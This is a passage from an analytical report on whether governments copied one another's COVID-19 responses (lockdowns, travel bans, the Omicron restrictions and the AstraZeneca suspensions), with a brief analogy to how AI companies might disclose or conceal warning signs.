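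Policy records support the panel's account. *Diffusion by Leadership* (2025), a study of the WHO's influence, examined the adoption of five measures worldwide: school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, domestic travel restrictions and international travel bans. Adoption changed little after the WHO's January declaration. A rise in global case numbers was associated with slower adoption, and only a rise in deaths was associated with faster adoption. *Diffusion by Leadership* interprets this as a sign that the first surge of cases, in China and its neighbours, did not worry most governments.

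This could have been an inaction cascade. Every government could see that most others were doing nothing, and few had found enough cases to have much evidence of their own. But there are simpler explanations. Closing a country's schools and workplaces is extremely expensive, and in early February an official could reasonably have thought an epidemic at home too unlikely to justify it. Governments were also reading the same public reports. If those reports seemed to describe a distant problem, governments could all have done nothing without paying attention to each other.

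Cost explains the lack of lockdowns better than it explains the lack of preparation. Ordering protective equipment or expanding testing costs far less than closing an economy. If such a step costs a hundredth of what it would save in an epidemic, it is worth taking when the probability of an epidemic is about 1%. Governments that neglected even these steps were probably not just weighing the evidence against the cost. They may have taken reassurance from one another or not been paying attention.

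Statistical studies can't settle whether there was a cascade of inaction, because they record when governments adopted measures but not when they decided against them. If each adoption by a neighbour makes a country act sooner, a region in which nobody has acted will stay inactive for longer. An inaction cascade would produce that pattern, but so would the absence of a visible epidemic in the region.

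The January declaration also fits poorly with the cascade explanation. In cascade theory, modest public evidence is enough to make rational followers consult their own evidence again, yet the declaration changed almost nothing. Governments may not have taken it as evidence about their own countries, or they may have reconsidered but had no private evidence that pointed the other way. They may also have held back for reasons that had little to do with learning, such as fear of being blamed for needless disruption.

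Some leaders also told the public not to worry. *The Sincerest Form of Flattery* (Givens and Mistur, 2020) collects statements by nationalist leaders, including the Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro, who called COVID-19 "a little flu", and the Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, who predicted on 3 February that the virus would die out even without vaccines. The similarity of the statements doesn't show that any of these leaders took the idea from another.

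### March: the rush

On 11 March the WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic and urged all countries to act. Unlike the January declaration, the word "pandemic" had no legal force under the WHO's rules. Within five days, 31 countries had closed their schools and 46 had cancelled public events. *Diffusion by Leadership* counts more adoptions of school closures, workplace closures and event cancellations in those five days than in the preceding nearly two and a half months.

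Many governments acted before they had an outbreak at home. Of the 157 countries that closed schools within 56 days of the first country to do so, 13 had not yet recorded a case. Altogether, 41 countries adopted at least one of the five measures before their first case, on average more than two weeks ahead. They must have been responding to something abroad, either the virus itself or other governments' reactions to it.

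Evidence about the danger had changed by then. Deaths had risen quickly outside China, and Italy had announced a national lockdown on 9 March. But governments had learned much less about which measures would work. As late as 2 April, *Adoption and impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19* (Imai, Gaythorpe and colleagues, 2020) noted that closures and similar measures had greatly reduced the spread of pandemic influenza but that researchers had studied them comparatively little for COVID-19. Lionello, Stranges and colleagues, who compiled the EU's official database of measures, acknowledged in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions in response to the COVID-19 pandemic in 30 European countries* (2022) that governments had sometimes acted with limited knowledge of the effects.

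New evidence of danger can explain why so many governments acted at the same time, but it is less obvious why they chose such similar measures. They may have copied each other, or they may all have taken the measures from the same list. On 28 February the WHO had published a report that praised China's lockdowns and suggested that countries with outbreaks plan for suspending large gatherings and closing schools and workplaces.

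*Diffusion by Leadership* tests the second possibility by comparing measures the WHO recommended with measures it discouraged. In the five days from 11 March, countries adopted the three recommended measures significantly faster than at other times. The study found no significant change for domestic travel restrictions or international travel bans, which the WHO advised against. This is some evidence that governments followed the WHO's advice on which measures to adopt, because if the declaration had merely frightened them, adoption of travel restrictions should have sped up too.

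The test has weaknesses. Many countries had banned some international travel before 11 March, leaving fewer that could still do so. The variable for the declaration marks only a five-day period, so it also captures anything else that happened then, including the reaction to Italy's lockdown. Governments kept restricting travel against the WHO's advice, and for all five measures the number of earlier adopters, in the region and worldwide, also predicted adoption. The study does not claim that the WHO was the main cause. But to the extent that governments acted on its declaration, the 31 school closures were not independent judgements.

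### Did governments copy their neighbours?

The most cited attempt to measure copying is *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020), which covers the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It tracked school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, restrictions on movement within the country and public information campaigns. The paper set out to explain why four of these five measures spread to about 80% of OECD countries within two weeks in March, even though the countries differed widely in the state of their hospitals, the age of their populations and their number of infections. The main analysis counted only nationwide measures and left out public transport closures, which only nine countries had imposed nationally.

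Sebhatu and colleagues used event-history analysis, a method that estimates how quickly something happens to those it has not yet happened to. Each country's clock started at its first confirmed case and ran until it adopted a given measure or until 30 March 2020. The data cover 36 countries and 138 adoptions. In the model, the rate at which country *i* adopts measure *j*, given that it has not yet done so, is

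*h*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × exp(*βX*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the baseline adoption rate *t* days after the first case, and *X* is the country's circumstances, such as deaths, hospital beds, population density, income and level of democracy. *X* also includes the number of countries in the same region that had already adopted the measure. The regions were Western, Eastern, Southern and Northern Europe, Asia and the Pacific, and the Americas. Each result is a hazard ratio, the factor by which the adoption rate changes when one of these circumstances increases by one unit.

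Each additional adoption in the region multiplied a country's adoption rate by 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). In the model, these effects compound, so three more adoptions would more than double the rate (1.32³ ≈ 2.3). The number of adopters in the region also predicted faster adoption when Sebhatu and colleagues analysed each measure separately.

A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of how soon it acted. The estimate was very imprecise, and it suggested slower adoption where more people had died. Densely populated countries, however, acted sooner, and countries with more hospital beds acted later, as one would expect if governments were partly considering how an epidemic would affect them.

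More democratic countries were slower to adopt lockdown measures. On a democracy index from 0 to 100, each additional point lowered the adoption rate by about 6% (hazard ratio 0.94). OECD countries average 83, and a difference of one standard deviation (nine points) implies a rate about 43% lower. But the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.88 to just under 1, so the true effect could be close to zero. The delay was mainly in closing schools and workplaces. Sebhatu and colleagues had predicted a delay because democratic leaders have to deal with courts, opposition parties and voters before they can restrict people's freedom.

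The researchers had not predicted that stronger democracies would also respond more to their neighbours. Their coefficients imply that one more adoption in the region raised the adoption rate by roughly a fifth in a country nine points below the average on the democracy index, and by about half in a country nine points above it. A leader who faces a free press and an election may have more to fear from looking slow, which would make this reputational herding. But the result was unexpected and came from 36 countries with mostly similar scores, so it is better treated as a hypothesis. It has some support, because the main results became stronger when the researchers limited the influence of extreme scores, such as those of Turkey and Hungary.

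### Copying or a common shock

Sebhatu and colleagues counted adoptions by neighbours to help distinguish copying from a common shock, which could also have made countries act sooner as the total number of adopters grew. They reasoned that copying should be strongest between neighbours, because officials hear more about nearby countries, find their experience more relevant, and are more likely to face unfavourable comparisons with them. A shock that hits every country equally should not produce this regional pattern.

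Additional checks partly support this argument. Counting adopters across the whole OECD instead of only those in the region gave similar but weaker results. Allowing for a change on 11 March, when the WHO declared a pandemic, did not alter the main findings. So a single shock that affected all OECD countries equally is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The epidemic was also regional, which makes copying hard to identify. Suppose that ten neighbouring governments ignore each other, and each closes its schools when its advisers expect hospitals to fill within three weeks. Because people travel between the ten countries, their epidemics grow more or less in step, and all ten close schools within a few days of each other, while recorded deaths are still close to zero. A researcher with these data would find that neighbours' closures strongly predict a country's own closure and that deaths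 barely do, even though no government copied another.

Controlling for deaths does not remove this problem, because people die weeks after they are infected. Confirmed cases are more up to date but depend on how much a country tests. Sebhatu and colleagues got the same main results with either measure, but neither captures officials' expectations of what would happen next, which were what mattered in mid-March.

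The model's baseline is also a problem because it depends on the number of days since a country's first case, and those first cases were weeks apart. The baseline therefore cannot account for news that reached every country on the same date. Because the number of adopters can only rise, it may partly act as a substitute for the date. The check for 11 March deals with one such date, but not with Italy's lockdown on 9 March or Imperial College London's influential projections of deaths, published on 16 March. Comparing regions on the same calendar day would be a stronger test.

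Studies of more countries have found similar patterns and face similar problems. Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2021), in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, used daily data from around the world and concluded that governments mimicked their geographic neighbours, countries with similar political systems and countries with related languages. Givens and Mistur then tested whether nationalist governments also followed one another, using a daily index that rated the strictness of each country's policies from 0 to 100, up to 13 July 2020. Among countries with above-average nationalism, stricter policies in one predicted stricter policies in the others a day later.

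That link became much weaker when Givens and Mistur controlled for geography, trade, political similarity and language. The coefficient for nationalist peers fell from 0.18 to 0.07, although the sample also shrank from 118 countries to 77. Much of the apparent affinity between nationalists therefore probably had other causes. Geography still had a clear effect, but political similarity and language did not, though both had mattered in the earlier study.

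The one-day lag is also a reason for caution. A government can hardly notice a foreign policy, debate it and enact its own version overnight, so a strong link from one day to the next may mean that countries were already moving together. Givens and Mistur acknowledge that their design can overstate how much countries copied one another, and that they cannot rule out changes over time in official health advice or public pressure.

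One of their results does favour copying. Neighbours' policies predicted a country's own policies, but in most versions of the analysis neighbours' case numbers did not. If governments had been responding only to a regional epidemic, those case numbers should have been a better predictor. Poor testing makes this evidence less conclusive, but a common shock doesn't easily explain the result.

A different approach borrows a measure from finance. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny devised it in 1992 to find out whether pension funds bought and sold the same shares together. For each share, it compares the proportion of funds that were buying with the average proportion across all shares, then subtracts the gap that chance alone would produce:

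herding = |*p* − *p̄*| − expected gap if funds decide independently.

If funds buy as often as they sell overall, but 15 of the 20 that traded a particular stock bought it, the raw gap is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the 20 funds traded independently, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.09, which leaves a herding score of 0.16.

*Herding in policy responses to coronavirus disease 2019* (*Science and Public Policy*, 2023) applied a modified version of the herding measure to containment policies between 18 January and 29 May 2020. Every policy showed some herding, which was weakest in China, stronger in the United States and strongest in the rest of the world. The study links this to risk aversion under uncertainty. But the measure only shows that decisions were more alike than they would be by chance, which a common shock could also cause.

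In *Fighting the COVID pandemic*, Alfano, Ercolano and Pinto (2022) interpret the similarity in the opposite way. They grouped the 14 European countries with more than ten million inhabitants by their policies at different stages of the first wave. With a few exceptions, such as Sweden and Poland, the countries adopted very similar strategies, which the researchers thought more likely to reflect the course of the pandemic than specific government strategies. Like the herding measure, however, grouping countries by similarity can't show what made them similar.

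Governments' responses may also have differed more than the OECD data suggest. In *The 'Great Lockdown' and its Determinants*, Ferraresi, Kotsogiannis and colleagues studied 132 countries and found that those on the same pandemic trajectory adopted very different lockdown strategies. Their findings differ from those of Sebhatu and colleagues partly because the two groups measured different things. Sebhatu and colleagues recorded whether and when a country adopted a nationwide measure, so a brief school closure counted the same as a long one. Ferraresi and colleagues looked at both the timing and the strictness of the measures.

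Copying probably played some part in the rush to lock down. The regional pattern recurs in several datasets, and neighbours' policies generally predicted a country's decisions better than the recorded state of the epidemic did. But the estimate of 1.32 probably overstates the effect of copying, because it likely includes some of the regional spread of the virus, and nobody has convincingly separated the two.

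### Why restrictions spread and reopenings did not

Later evidence suggests that governments followed one another into lockdown but not out of it, although Sebhatu and colleagues had expected them to do both. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, analysed daily data on policy strictness and the course of the epidemic in OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. A country tended to tighten its restrictions in the days after its neighbours tightened theirs, but the researchers found no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed restrictions.

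This asymmetry is weak evidence against a pure common shock. If governments had been responding only to a shared epidemic, they would probably have loosened together as infections fell, much as they had tightened together when infections rose. But a common shock could still produce the asymmetry, because outbreaks often grow suddenly and decline slowly. Governments also tended to lift restrictions in stages, which makes any shared timing harder to detect.

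Whether governments copied reopenings as well as restrictions helps show why they followed each other. A government that wants to learn should be interested in a neighbour's reopening, because the decision may reflect reassuring evidence and the outcome soon shows whether infections rise again. If governments copied restrictions but ignored reopenings, fear of blame for a new surge is a more natural explanation than learning.

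Caution about relaxing could also be rational, because when infections can double within days, relaxing too early may do much more damage than relaxing a week too late. A government that believed this would need stronger evidence to loosen restrictions than to tighten them, even if it did not care about its reputation. It should still pay some attention to what happens after others reopen, so this explains caution better than it explains the absence of any effect.

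In *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an essay published by the free-market foundation ECAEF, one of the researchers gives three further reasons why restrictions lasted. Emergency committees and prominent experts had an interest in maintaining them. Governments and the public overestimated the risk of lifting measures and underestimated the harm of keeping them, especially for schools. Leaders who had defended strict rules also did not want to seem inconsistent. These are the researcher's interpretations, and the second assumes that reopening was safer than people believed, which can't be inferred from how policies spread. The journal article says only that some repeals "might have been" delayed too long.

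Curini and colleagues also found that countries with weaker institutions followed their neighbours more, which is hard to reconcile with Sebhatu and colleagues' finding that stronger democracies were more likely to follow others. Democracy and institutional quality are different, but they often go together in the OECD. Sebhatu and colleagues studied the first weeks of the pandemic, while Curini and colleagues covered more than two years. A well-run democracy might copy others in the first panic and rely more on its own data later. The evidence does not show whether this happened, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting which governments will herd in another crisis.

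### When following others makes sense

Suppose infections double every three days, and so grow about 25-fold in two weeks (2<sup>14/3</sup> ≈ 25). A government whose epidemic is two weeks behind its neighbour's can use conditions in the neighbour's hospitals to predict conditions in its own two weeks later. Its death count is still low, and many of the infections that will fill its wards have yet to occur. If the government waits for domestic figures to justify a lockdown, it will act far too late. In these circumstances, a weak link between a country's deaths and its policies could be a sign of good judgement.

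This argument best supports learning from a neighbour's epidemic. It supports copying the neighbour's policy only if that policy is a reasonable response, and it does not show that countries at different stages should act on the same day. Sebhatu and colleagues point out that a country that closes too early endures weeks of restrictions while few people are infected, and that people may then stop complying when it matters most. How serious this objection is depends on the government's aim. A government that wants to suppress the virus does best to act while infections are few, whereas one that wants to spread infections out so that hospitals can cope has more reason to wait.

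A neighbour's lockdown can also change how much a government gains from its own. Cui, Heal and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Responses to COVID-19 in the USA*, modelled American states' choices about social distancing and masks as a game in which each state's best choice depends on what the others do. They found that states strongly influenced one another, and that if enough of them adopted a measure, they could tip the rest into doing the same. One plausible reason is that a state gains more from suppressing the virus when fewer infections arrive from its neighbours. Following others would then be sensible even if their decisions revealed nothing about the danger.

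Britain's response shows that failing to follow other governments can be harmful. According to Givens and Mistur, Britain let bars and nightclubs stay open while the rest of Europe was closing them. It asked people to take voluntary precautions on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the response had been "too little, too late". The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry's modelling suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, said this would have reduced deaths up to 1 July by 48% (RNZ, 2025).

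The figure comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but it is not extreme. A 48% reduction is about what one would expect if infections were doubling every week, much slower than the three days in the example above. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the inquiry also found that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "undoubtedly saved lives".

If that is right, many governments may have adopted a better policy by copying each other than they would have chosen alone. The diffusion studies don't contradict this, because they measure what influenced governments, not whether the measures worked. Sebhatu and colleagues say they cannot judge the best time for any country to act, but they think following others may have led some countries to lock down too early and others too late. It is consistent to believe that governments herded in March 2020 and that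 most of them were right to act, or that the first lockdowns were justified but lasted too long.

Hallett's inquiry, like the international panel, called February a lost month and said that with earlier restrictions the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. By mid-March, weeks of inaction had left British ministers with no realistic alternative to a lockdown and little time to examine whether it suited their country or to work out how to end it.

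## COVID-19 travel restrictions, from China to Omicron

Governments that did little at home in February 2020 acted much faster at their borders. Worsnop found in *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre* that 125 of the 196 states in the main treaty on disease outbreaks had restricted international travel before 29 February, although the WHO had advised against it. Many governments therefore took the warning seriously enough to act during the "lost month", but chose a measure whose burden fell partly on foreigners.

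Travel bans also differ from lockdowns in that they often penalise the country that reported the danger. When South Africa and Botswana reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments shut out travellers from southern Africa within days. Such bans may make governments less willing to report future dangers.

### Closing the border to China, then to everyone

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that states revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, aim to control disease without unnecessary interference with travel and trade. The two aims are connected, because a government has more reason to report an outbreak promptly if it doesn't expect other countries to cut off travel and trade with it.

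When the WHO declares an emergency, it advises states on travel measures. States may go further than it recommends, but Article 43 of the International Health Regulations requires their measures to have a scientific basis and to restrict travel no more than available alternatives that would protect health equally well. A government that turns travellers away, or delays them by more than 24 hours, must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours. The WHO shares these with other states and can ask the government to reconsider, but has little power to enforce the request. A rule like this could help prevent cascades because it requires governments to disclose some of the evidence behind their decisions.

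On 24 January 2020, the WHO advised against any restriction of international traffic. It repeated the advice on 30 January in its *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), which declared an emergency and reported 83 cases in 18 countries outside China. By then 55 states had restricted travel, according to Worsnop. *The adoption of international travel measures* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher figure, over 60% of the WHO's 194 members, because it includes milder steps such as health screening. The earliest measure in its data is Taiwan's, which targeted travellers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day Chinese authorities notified the WHO.

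At first most governments targeted China. About 40% of WHO members had a travel measure against it at the end of January, and more than 80% did by the pandemic declaration on 11 March. Governments then targeted Italy, Iran and South Korea. Almost no country had singled them out before the last week of February, but within three weeks about 60% had. In the third week of March, 177 of the 194 members adopted new measures, increasingly against every country. Only six members had closed their borders entirely before 11 March, but 56% had done so by the end of the year.

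Few governments explained their travel restrictions promptly. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) of 28 February lists official notifications from 41 states. By Worsnop's count, that was about a third of the states that had restricted travel. Their main reasons were a lack of capacity to diagnose and treat the disease, the vulnerability of small islands, and uncertainty about the virus. The number had risen to 136 by 25 March, according to the WHO's *Situation Report* of 27 March. But only some notifications included a justification, and Worsnop could not establish whether the WHO had evaluated those it received. Most governments watching others close their borders therefore saw the decisions but little of the reasoning, much as in the basic cascade model.

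### Why governments restricted travel

Bickley, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, studied the timing of travel restrictions in 185 countries with a method similar to the one Sebhatu and colleagues used for lockdowns. They defined a country's neighbours by tourism, giving more weight to places that sent it more visitors. Stricter policies among these neighbours predicted faster adoption, with a hazard ratio of about 1.4. A country's own case numbers had no clear effect.

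This resembles the finding for lockdowns, but infections among the neighbours also predicted adoption, even after Bickley and colleagues accounted for the neighbours' policies. So governments seem to have responded to the danger abroad as well as to other governments' reactions. Ignoring domestic cases is also less strange here, since a travel ban is meant to keep infections out.

The figure of 1.4 probably reflects more than copying. The analysis treats the periods before and after 11 March separately, so the pandemic declaration does not explain the result, but other shared news could. A neighbour's ban can also divert travellers to countries that are still open, which gives those countries their own reason to close. Some governments also coordinated their restrictions, which is why Worsnop left the members of Europe's passport-free Schengen area out of her analysis of timing.

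Allowing for when the virus reached them, more globalised countries generally restricted travel sooner. An increase in globalisation equal to the gap between Paraguay and New Zealand raised the adoption rate by 75 to 80%. But in countries with highly effective governments, such as Austria, more globalisation slightly lowered the rate. Bickley and colleagues suggest that these governments had more confidence in their health systems, felt bound by trade agreements or wanted to learn from others first. If they were waiting to learn, some of the best-informed governments held back while less capable ones set the example.

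Worsnop points to domestic politics, arguing that many governments used border restrictions as "security theatre", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Blaming a disease on foreigners should appeal especially to nationalist governments, which she identified from experts' ratings of how governments justify their rule. Even after accounting for the risk of infection, nationalist governments were more likely to restrict travel before 29 February and did so sooner. They were also slower to follow up with stay-at-home orders. The slower stay-at-home orders are the most informative result, because governments that were simply more worried about the virus should have taken both steps sooner. This result also suggests that some governments acted alike because they had similar supporters to please, and would have done so without watching each other.

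The WHO's warning may have contributed to the travel restrictions. Grépin and colleagues report that *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) found a link between the pandemic declaration and the timing of travel measures, even after controlling for media attention and case numbers. *Diffusion by Leadership* found no such link for travel bans, perhaps because it counted fewer kinds of measure over a shorter time. If the 2022 result is right, governments believed the WHO's warning but ignored its advice on travel measures. An official body that confirmed a warning about AI could likewise prompt restrictions that the body itself thought useless.

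### When closing a border helps

How much a ban achieves depends mainly on whether the virus is already spreading inside the country. Suppose that infections double every three days and that every outbreak begins with an infected traveller. If a government blocks a fraction *f* of these travellers before any of them arrive, it delays the epidemic by

delay = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[1/(1 − *f*)].

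Blocking 90% of infected travellers delays the epidemic by about ten days, and blocking 99% delays it by about twenty. But if the country already has 1,000 infections and receives ten infected travellers a day, those 1,000 people will infect about 260 others within a day, so blocking all infected travellers from then on delays the epidemic by only about four hours.

Estimates for early 2020 are similar in size. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a model in which restrictions on travel from China produced a delay of 11 days for Africa and 9 for South America. Such a delay is valuable only if a government uses it to prepare.

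*Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission* (Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues, 2023) compared transmission before and after closures in 166 countries. By 5 February 2020, countries with a fifth of the world's population had closed their borders to travellers from particular places, but this did not slow the global spread. By 19 March, countries with the same share of the population had closed to travellers from everywhere, and the average number of people whom each infected person went on to infect fell by about 0.6. Within individual countries, transmission slowed after 41 of the 103 complete closures analysed and sped up after 28. Countries that closed after 21 March tended to do worst.

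Lockdowns may explain much of the improvement in March, since many governments imposed them in the same weeks. Poirier and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of border closures from that of other measures. The global effect also becomes unclear if one assumes that closures take a week or more to affect case numbers, and infections can easily take that long to appear in the statistics.

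The case for early closure is strongest for islands. They have few points of entry and can close to everyone, so the virus cannot reach them through a third country. Samoa and Tonga closed their borders in March 2020 and had no community outbreak until early 2022, when most adults were already vaccinated. Larger islands could gain time too. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* (Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Australia's near-total closure delayed the arrival of the Delta variant in 2021 by a median of 49 days.

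The WHO (2020) partly conceded the point in revised advice on 29 February. It still opposed restrictions in general but accepted that they might be temporarily useful in "settings with few international connections and limited response capacities". By then, fourteen small island states had notified it of restrictions. In May, Clift (2020) argued that the WHO needed to rethink its approach in *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House. Later research gives him some support. According to Grépin and colleagues, quarantine combined with testing may be worthwhile if countries apply it early and to nearly all travellers.

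So governments that defied the WHO were not necessarily wrong, and those that copied a country that closed its borders early may have benefited. The WHO also had to consider the harm to countries cut off by travel bans, which a government deciding for itself can ignore. Many governments made the weaker choice of banning travellers from one country after the virus had reached several others.

### Omicron

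On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced a heavily mutated new variant that laboratories in South Africa and Botswana had found. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. *Omicron*, an article on the lessons of the discovery, identifies Britain as the first country to impose a ban, though Israel announced restrictions the same day. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron and classified it as a variant of concern. The same day, EU countries agreed to suspend travel from the region, and the United States announced restrictions on eight countries. Israel and Japan soon barred nearly all foreign visitors.

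Governments gave much the same reason for their bans. They said the variant might spread faster and evade vaccines, and a ban would gain time to find out. But Omicron had often arrived before the bans began. *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant* reports that California's first known case was a traveller who had returned from South Africa on 22 November, four days before the United States announced its restrictions. Gangavarapu and colleagues studied countries with good genetic surveillance and many travellers from the place where scientists first detected the variant. Omicron had reached these countries a median of ten days before restrictions began. For Delta, the gap was more than a month.

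A late ban can still reduce the number of new outbreaks. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimates that Canada's bans against several variants prevented about 970,000 diagnosed cases (range 321,000 to just over a million). The suspension of flights from India during the Delta wave accounted for over 700,000 of them. These figures assume that the travellers Canada kept out would have spread the virus much as those who got in did. By contrast, Gangavarapu and colleagues attribute about 80% of Delta transmission in Iraq to infections that entered before the country banned travel from India. Governments had less time with Omicron than with Delta because Omicron spread faster, and the delay from a ban is proportional to the doubling time.

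The bans did not last long. Britain lifted its own on 15 December, by which time Omicron was the dominant strain there, and the United States followed on 31 December. The bans were probably easy to reverse because anyone could see that they no longer served their purpose once the variant was everywhere. When the effect of a restriction is harder to observe, governments may keep it longer. Hong Kong extended its border restrictions with mainland China four times in 2020, and *Evaluating the effectiveness of Hong Kong's border restriction policy* finds no benefit from the extensions.

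It is hard to tell how far governments copied Britain. They all received the same news within a day, and many had banned travel over earlier variants, so they could act quickly without a foreign example. Their choice of targets is slightly stronger evidence of copying. Britain and the United States both restricted travel from Lesotho and Zimbabwe, which had not yet reported the variant, but not from Belgium, which confirmed a case on 26 November. South Africa's neighbours probably had undetected cases, so there was some reason to include them, but the lists were similar enough that some governments may have copied another's. *Evaluation of COVID-19 pandemic management in Türkiye* notes that African leaders called the bans discriminatory.

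### The penalty for reporting first

South Africa found Omicron early because it had good laboratories and scientists who published their results quickly. Other countries responded by cutting many of its air links at the start of its summer tourist season. *Omicron* reports the concern that this would discourage other countries from reporting discoveries, and Kobayashi (2023), in *No Entry in a Pandemic*, argues more generally that border closures encourage governments to conceal or downplay outbreaks.

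Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, turns this argument into a formal model. A country with a severe outbreak can report it or conceal it. If it reports, others send an amount of help *m* and impose restrictions of strength *b*, so reporting pays if *m* is greater than *b*. Their best responses are

*m* = (1 + *α*)/*γ* and *b* = (1 − *α*)/*λ*.

Here *α* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the other countries' interests are tied to those of the country with the outbreak, while *γ* and *λ* reflect how costly it is for them to help and to impose restrictions. It follows that a country gains from reporting only if

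*α* > (*γ* − *λ*)/(*γ* + *λ*).

If the cost parameter for help is three times the one for restrictions, the threshold is 1/2. Countries with closer ties report and receive help, while more isolated ones don't report because they expect mainly restrictions.

The model also predicts that isolated countries will report more outbreaks if concealment stops working. Before the 2005 reform, the WHO could not publish news of an outbreak without the affected country's consent. During the SARS epidemic, it received an early alert about southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government dismissed its request for information, and the WHO did not issue its first global alert until 12 March 2003. The revised regulations allow the WHO to publish without consent, so restrictions may follow even if a country stays silent, which gives isolated countries less reason to conceal an outbreak.

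To test this, Ge collected 2,874 WHO outbreak reports and compared 151 countries between 1996 and 2019. Ge measured a country's isolation by how much its UN votes differed from those of the United States. After the reform, reports from isolated countries increased relative to reports from others. Countries that voted differently from China or Russia showed no similar increase, which fits the theory if governments feared American and allied restrictions in particular.

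This is fairly good evidence that fear of restrictions had discouraged governments from reporting outbreaks, but it is indirect, because nobody can count the outbreaks that governments successfully hid. SARS may also have changed what governments thought they owed one another, although Ge's result still holds in a test for this. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate more than triples when Ge allows each country's reporting to follow its own trend over time.

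There is not yet evidence that the Omicron bans led any government to withhold information, though researchers have warned that they might deter reporting. Britain and other countries banned travellers from South Africa in December 2020, after South African scientists reported the Beta variant, but the country's scientists reported Omicron just as openly eleven months later. Scientists who value publication may be harder to deter than ministries that worry about tourism.

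The parallel with AI is an inference. A company that publishes evidence that its models are speeding up their own development makes itself a target for restrictions, while a rival with the same evidence can say nothing and carry on. A country may face the same choice if it expects others to respond to disclosure by refusing its models or cutting off its chip supply. In Ge's terms, whoever discloses can expect restrictions and little help, so whoever sees the next sign of acceleration may keep it private.

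But companies also have incentives for disclosure that South Africa lacked. Evidence of rapid progress can attract investors, and a leading developer may welcome rules that bind its competitors. If the danger is in the company's laboratory, restricting the company may also reduce it directly, whereas a flight ban does little once the virus has left the country. No test comparable to Ge's exists for AI companies. Anthropic let METR publish an assessment of its internal data in October 2026, four months after the American government restricted access to Anthropic's models. This is weak evidence against deterrence, since it isn't clear that the restriction was a response to anything the company had disclosed.

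If companies withhold alarms, their silence is less reassuring. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a danger has a 10% prior probability and that each of three developers has an independent signal that is right two times in three. If all of them would disclose an alarm, their silence lowers the probability to 1.4%. If each would conceal an alarm half the time, the same silence lowers it only to 5.4%. A government with a 5% threshold for acting should act only in the second case, and it may have no way of knowing which case it is in.

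## The AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions of March 2021

In March 2021, most EU countries stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine within about a week of one another, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the whole EU, was still examining the evidence. Some officials said openly that they were following other countries. Statistical studies of lockdowns and travel bans, by contrast, can only infer why governments acted alike.

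### From one batch to seventeen countries

On 7 March Austria stopped using one batch of the vaccine. City A.M.'s *Norway and Denmark suspend Astrazeneca vaccine rollout as a ‘precaution’* reports that a person given a dose from that batch had died of a blood clot, and that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg also paused its use. The EMA said that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population.

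On 11 March Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the vaccine altogether. The Danish Medicines Agency reported one death in Denmark but no evidence to conclude that the vaccine had caused it (*Drug regulatory authorities are investigating reports of blood clots after AstraZeneca vaccinations*, 2021). The Danish Health Authority (2021) called its decision a precaution and set the pause at 14 days. The EMA opened an investigation.

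Germany suspended the vaccine on 15 March after seven vaccinated people developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une forme spécifique de thrombose veineuse cérébrale à l’origine de la suspension*. Italy, France and Spain followed the same day. By 16 March, 17 of the 27 EU states had suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022).

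On 18 March the European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. The agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) stated that a causal link with the rare clots is "not proven, but is possible". Most countries quickly resumed vaccination. The agency went further on 7 April, when its *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) reported that it had found a possible link.

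The numbers of known cases and doses changed considerably over these weeks. The second count in the table comes from *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022).

| Date and type of clot | Cases | Vaccinated | Cases per million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March, mixed types | 22 | 3 million | 7.3 | City A.M. |
| 10 March, mixed types | 30 | 5 million | 6.0 | Jain and Lorgelly |
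| 15 March, brain veins, Germany only | 7 | 1.6 million | 4.4 | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
| 18 March, brain veins, Europe | 18 | 20 million | 0.9 | European Medicines Agency |
| 22 March, brain veins, Europe | 62 | 25 million | 2.5 | European Medicines Agency |

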